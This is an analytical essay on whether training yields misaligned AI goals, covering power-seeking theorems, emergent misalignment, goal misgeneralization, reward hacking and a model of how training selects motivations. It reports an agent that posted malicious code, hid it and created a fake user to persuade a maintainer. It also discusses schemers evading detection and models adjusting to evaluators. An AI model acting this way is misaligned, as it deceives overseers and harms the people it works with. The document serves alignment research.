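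An outcome can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. In Gallow's example, someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Gallow concludes that even if an AI's desires are random, the biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Gallow also thinks it is reasonable to doubt that the desires would be random, because training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task.

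Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that most goals make power useful. Like the theorems, the paper treats all permutations of a utility function as equally likely. It supports the general idea, but finds that no suitable definition of power can rank all of an AI's options unless we know something about the AI's goals. The idea therefore often fails to predict what an AI will do, though it is more useful when an AI has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

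The corridor example suggests why. If the AI could also shut down from inside the corridor, it would lose nothing in the long run by going there, whichever ending it preferred. This would be true for every reward function, so there would be no need to count them. But this argument assumes that the AI cares only about the ending. An AI that objected to taking power from people might refuse to enter the corridor.

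### What a defence would need to show

Turner no longer treats the theorems as evidence of risk. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the explainer calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's main objection is that the explainer portrays reward unrealistically. In training, reward mostly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, so the finished AI need not want reward or try to maximize it. In the same note, Turner says the later paper treats reward functions more realistically, but in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) describes both papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

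The theorems do not depend on a uniform distribution of rewards. They hold within the orbit of every reward function, and of every probability distribution over reward functions. This is stronger than agreement among a few reasonable measures, but the theorems still count every permutation in an orbit equally. Suppose that 99% of the AIs that a training process produces prefer shutdown. Three-quarters of the permutations of this distribution favour one of the rooms instead, as the theorems require, but the AIs we get will still nearly always shut down.

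Retargetability is a better defence because it can be a property of the training process, so the trained AI does not have to be optimal or want reward. Developers want training processes that they can aim at many tasks, so useful ones will probably be retargetable. This answers much of Turner's objection. But the theorem then counts settings of the training process, which developers choose, and if they can aim the process at any of the four endings, they can aim it at shutdown.

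This defence depends on showing that changing the rewards in real training redirects capable AIs towards outcomes that require power. So far this is speculation, as Turner and Tadepalli say. The defence also needs evidence that the settings developers use, including mistaken ones, lead to power-seeking nearly as often as random permutations do.

That could happen if training doesn't determine the value of shutdown. If an AI never encounters shutdown in training, reward functions that rank shutdown first and those that rank it last may fit its training equally well, and the permutations might then be a reasonable guide. If developers instead train the AI on many varied cases in which it has to accept shutdown, most of the permutations no longer fit the training, and the count must exclude them.

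## Replacing the ratio with evidence about training

Experiments can partly show which goals a training run rules out and which of the remaining ones it tends to produce. Researchers can train a model on data that fit two motivations, then test it in situations where the two lead to different behaviour. They can also vary the data to see how large a change is needed to alter the result.

### A preference for broad misbehaviour

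Jan Betley and colleagues found one such preference by accident. They *fine-tuned* finished language models, training them a little further on new data, to write code with security flaws. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

Counting gives no reason to expect that a model that learns to give bad medical advice will also give bad advice on other topics. Suppose its advice on each of ten other topics can be either good or bad. Then 1,024 combinations fit the training data, and good advice on all ten and bad advice on all ten each account for one.

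In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that training more readily produces general misalignment than misalignment confined to one domain. (Edward Turner, not Alex Turner of the power-seeking theorems, is the coauthor.) They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

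Mixing in good advice on other topics did not confine the problem to medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With 12 good examples for each bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Adding a penalty during training worked better. The team had another model rewrite the medical examples as similar ones about other subjects, such as finance, and penalized any change in the fine-tuned model's predictions on them. They measured this change by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models seemed aligned until the team scaled up the changes from fine-tuning, which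 made the general misalignment appear.

So the narrow solution exists, and the model can represent it. To see why training avoids it, the team compared three pairs of narrow and general solutions. One pair used a single list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and the other two used small sets of extra weights. There were three tests:

1. They multiplied the learned numbers by various factors and measured the training loss each time. The general solution reached a lower loss, typically at a smaller overall size. The narrow one had a higher loss even at its best size.
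2. They replaced the learned numbers x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 0.8 of x and adds 0.6 of y. The narrow solution got worse faster.
3. They started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and went on training. The model returned to the general solution.

The last test matters most here because it follows the training dynamics. Without the penalty, training leaves the narrow solution, so it would not end there. The noise test is closer to measuring the volume around a trained network, and it supports the same conclusion. Adding the penalty to a general solution eventually produced the narrow one, so developers can still choose which solution training reaches if they know what to penalize.

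It is less clear why the general solution fits the medical data better. One of the researchers suggested, only as a possible explanation, that a narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that the training loss penalizes the test's rare failures heavily. Suppose that a broadly misaligned model always gives the next word of the training answer a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A narrow model gives it 0.6 on 95% of the questions but 0.001 on the 5% that it fails to recognize as medical. Its average penalty is higher, at 0.83, even though it does better on most questions. A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical.

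The word "general" may also be too strong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07. These figures come from whichever layer of each network gave the best result, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger, but the pattern holds across many layers.

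The form of the data also mattered. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also looked for a shared "misalignment direction" inside the models. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

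The two sets of results are consistent if a behaviour spreads from the training data to inputs that the model represents as similar. The general questions in these experiments are ordinary conversation, which is more like advice than code. Forecasting the spread then requires measurements of the model and the data, which Li and colleagues could make before fine-tuning began.

### How much data it takes to change a goal

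An older experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it elsewhere. The agents still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. In a similar experiment reported in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved right.

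Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. The 2023 experiment used 100,000 training levels, so 2% would be 2,000 levels.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level learned to fetch them from anywhere. Many other policies fit that training equally well, such as fetching the coin if it is in the rightmost fifth and running right otherwise. There is a different policy for every choice of what to do about coins further left, so the bad policies vastly outnumber the good one, and someone counting policies would have expected the agent to learn a bad one.

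Other goals were harder to correct. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to head for the corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in an increasingly large region around it, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Training also produced preferences that the designers had not chosen. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

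Even in CoinRun, it is hard to identify a single goal for the agent. The part of the network that estimated future reward gave the highest value to being next to the end wall, where the coin had always been. When the researchers made the wall passable, the part that chose actions kept moving the agent right, through the wall, in all 114 trials. A list of possible goals with one entry per agent would leave out this kind of mismatch.

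In the medical experiments, good advice on other topics had the same role as the randomly placed coins in CoinRun, because it separates "bad about medicine" from "bad about everything". Yet the model still became generally misaligned when five-sixths of the data was good, whereas placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to fix most of the problem in CoinRun. One possible reason is that the language model already had a broad concept of misbehaviour, while the CoinRun agents learned from scratch. The amount of data needed varies so much that it has to be measured in experiments on the kind of system in question.

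Good behaviour can spread as well. In 2026 OpenAI used *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, on realistic scenarios that targeted traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction. It reported broad improvements on alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with only 100 training steps of 512 answers each. The improvement carried over to new subjects, and the model became harder to corrupt with requests to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the training data were not good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

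Any of these corrections might fail on a schemer, because it would fetch the coin wherever it was as long as that served its plans.

### When the grader rewards the wrong behaviour

In CoinRun the reward was correct, because the designers really did want the agent to get the coin. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, argued in November 2026 that real rewards are often not like this. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the central point, that training rewards an AI for getting a high score and not for helping people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

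1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high score from the grader, which may be a person, a set of automatic tests or another model.
2. Graders make mistakes, so a model can sometimes score higher by exploiting a mistake than by doing what its developers want. This is *reward hacking*.
3. Training therefore favours reward hacking whenever a model discovers it.
4. More capable models discover more ways to do it, and people find it harder to check their work.

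This argument relies on a bias, so refuting the count of goals doesn't weaken it. It could be right even if most possible goals were good. Suppose that 90% of the models that fit early training have acceptable motivations, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in their favour. If each later round of training multiplies those odds by 0.99 because cheating gets slightly more reward, the odds fall below 1 to 1 after 219 rounds. If the factor were 1.01 instead, the odds would keep improving.

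Christiano's example comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. It then hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user to persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. The argument predicts this sort of behaviour, but one episode cannot show that rewards for high scores caused it.

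In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning could become misaligned more broadly, much as models do after fine-tuning on insecure code.

The third step is the weakest, because training cannot strengthen a trick that the model never tries. Developers also notice some tricks and correct the grader. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. On testing, Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware of being tested, and reports his view that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

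### The influence of human data

Human text and feedback can bias training in the other direction. A language model first learns to predict what people write, so it acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone rewards it for completing tasks. Developers can then use those concepts to describe the character they want, and reward answers that fit the description.

Today's models provide some evidence that this works. Hubinger, who had argued in 2022 that schemers are the most numerous kind of model, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned. If he had to choose, he would probably pick the values Claude 3 Opus would hold after ideal reflection over those a median human would, but he was still very worried about future models.

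Human data can also favour bad characters, because people write about villains and ordinary people sometimes want power. The medical experiments suggest that language models learn an efficient concept of general misbehaviour from their original training, and that a little bad advice can then bring it out. The success with beneficial traits may also depend on the models having learned a broad concept. If so, human data make a few broad characters easy to reach, and later training influences which one appears.

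### Combining a prior with selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris propose a model that can include the effects of both human data and flawed rewards. Its basic unit is a *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, such as one that makes it reach for rubbish when some is in view. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about some result.

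They compare this to updating a prior belief on evidence. In simplified form,

final weight of a motivation ∝ prior weight × effect of selection

The prior covers everything that favours a motivation apart from how well its behaviour scores, such as the influence of human text and any preference for simple or fast computations. Selection depends on behaviour. In one example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for getting good grades from a model that reviews its work. If some of the tests contain errors, an agent that wants only correct code will score lower than one that also passes the faulty tests.

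Three kinds of motivation can earn full reward. A *fitness-seeker* wants the reward itself, or something close to it, such as having its behaviour strengthened. The second kind is that of schemers, and the third is a mixture of narrower drives that together earn full reward. These drives may depend on context. For instance, one of Anthropic's models was motivated to reward hack when writing code but behaved well in chat.

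Made-up numbers show how the prior and selection interact. Suppose the prior weights are 80 for the intended motivation, 15 for reward-seeking and 5 for scheming, and selection multiplies them by 1, 4 and 3.9. Scheming gets a slightly lower multiplier than reward-seeking because schemers sometimes give themselves away. The final shares are 50%, 38% and 12%. If the same selection acts twice, they become 20%, 61% and 19%. A favourable prior therefore keeps the intended motivation's share the largest only as long as selection against it stays weak.

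Mallen and Shlegeris expect human imitation to matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning. They also point out that current models stay fairly close to what they learned from text, partly because many never discover the reward hacks that training would have strengthened. It is unclear how these two trends will balance out in more capable systems.

In this model, the number of possible schemers favours them over fitness-seekers, but it is only one influence on the prior. The extra reasoning that scheming requires may count against schemers. A schemer that does nothing except earn reward may also lose its other tendencies and become a reward-seeker.

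The model also suggests tests in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even if the developers then retrained it before release. A schemer would be more likely to refuse, to avoid detection. Testing and retraining therefore select against reward-seekers, but they can select for competent schemers if developers cannot recognize them.

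The order of events in training may limit what the model can predict. For example, an AI that gets caught trying one reward hack early on may never try a subtler version that would have worked. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. The model also needs somebody to supply its numbers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes a step towards this with a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Its researchers tested the framework on several training pipelines.

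### Acceptable goals are one in 2^100

Someone might argue that only one in 2^100 goals is acceptable, so training will miss the acceptable ones. If that fraction is right, training needs an enrichment of 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29, to have an even chance of success. The five checks show what evidence could support the conclusion.

The fraction of goals that are acceptable depends on how the goals are listed. If a goal is described by 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether the AI accepts shutdown, and all of them must be right, the fraction is one in 2^100. If ten of those features don't matter, it rises to one in 2^90. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* uses a much shorter list, grouped by the part of training that would produce each goal, which includes getting high scores and pursuing things that went along with high scores. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*,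 suggests that cognitive patterns may be a better vocabulary because they correspond more closely to how training works. Anyone defending the figure of one in 2^100 would have to define an acceptable goal and estimate the share of weight settings that produce one.

The second check is whether training spreads over these goals. If it did, runs that began with different models or used different data would end up with the same mix of goals. The fine-tuning experiments are evidence against this, since the original model's internal activity predicted where the harmful behaviour would appear. That evidence does not make a good outcome likely, because training that doesn't spread could also stay in a bad part of the space.

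The third check, for bias, matters most. Suppose each of the 100 features independently ends up right with the same probability. The table shows the chance that all 100 are right, and how that chance changes if training has no effect on ten of them, so that each of those ten is right half the time.

| Chance that training gets a feature right | Training affects all 100 features | Training affects only 90 |
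| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^30 |
| 90% | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 13 million |
| 99% | 37% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1 in 1,100 |

The fraction of acceptable goals is one in 2^100 in every case, but the chance of success ranges from practically zero to 90%. As with the protein chain, even a strong bias fails if it doesn't affect some of the features. Christiano's argument suggests that flawed graders cause a worse problem by pushing some features the wrong way.

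But the features are probably not independent. If a single broad trait controlled all 100, the chance of success would be the chance of getting that trait right. Emergent misalignment and the experiments with beneficial traits both suggest that many features move together. The results on distance suggest that they do so less in situations unlike the training data, which may include an AI's first real opportunity to take power. We therefore need to measure which features training affects, in which direction, and how far the effects carry over to new situations.

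The fourth check would be to repeat a realistic training process many times and see which motivations the high-scoring models have. In a similar toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small model 60 times while it chose its own rewards. The prompts and their order were the same each time, but the results ranged from a lover of the universe to a Party loyalist. If 60 realistic runs produced no acceptable model, the true rate would probably be below 5%, but that limit is still far above one in 2^100. If three of the 60 runs produced an acceptable model, a forecast based on the count would be wrong by more than 28 orders of magnitude.

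Classifying the models is the harder part. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training could improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its underlying drives. Researchers would need tests in which models with different motivations would behave differently, such as offering a reward for doing harm, and the models would have to not realise they were being tested.

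Nobody can yet carry out the last check, random sampling, on a capable language model. A very small version of CoinRun would be a more practical start, because it is easy to see whether an agent follows the coin when it moves. If almost none of the sampled agents followed the coin, that would support the claim that acceptable goals are rare by volume, but it would not show that training misses them, since gradient descent can do much better than random sampling.

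On the present evidence, the figure of one in 2^100 should barely change anyone's estimate of how likely training is to produce acceptable goals. That estimate should depend much more on the evidence that graders reward some unacceptable behaviour, that models can recognize tests, and that good behaviour can spread beyond the cases in which developers reward it.
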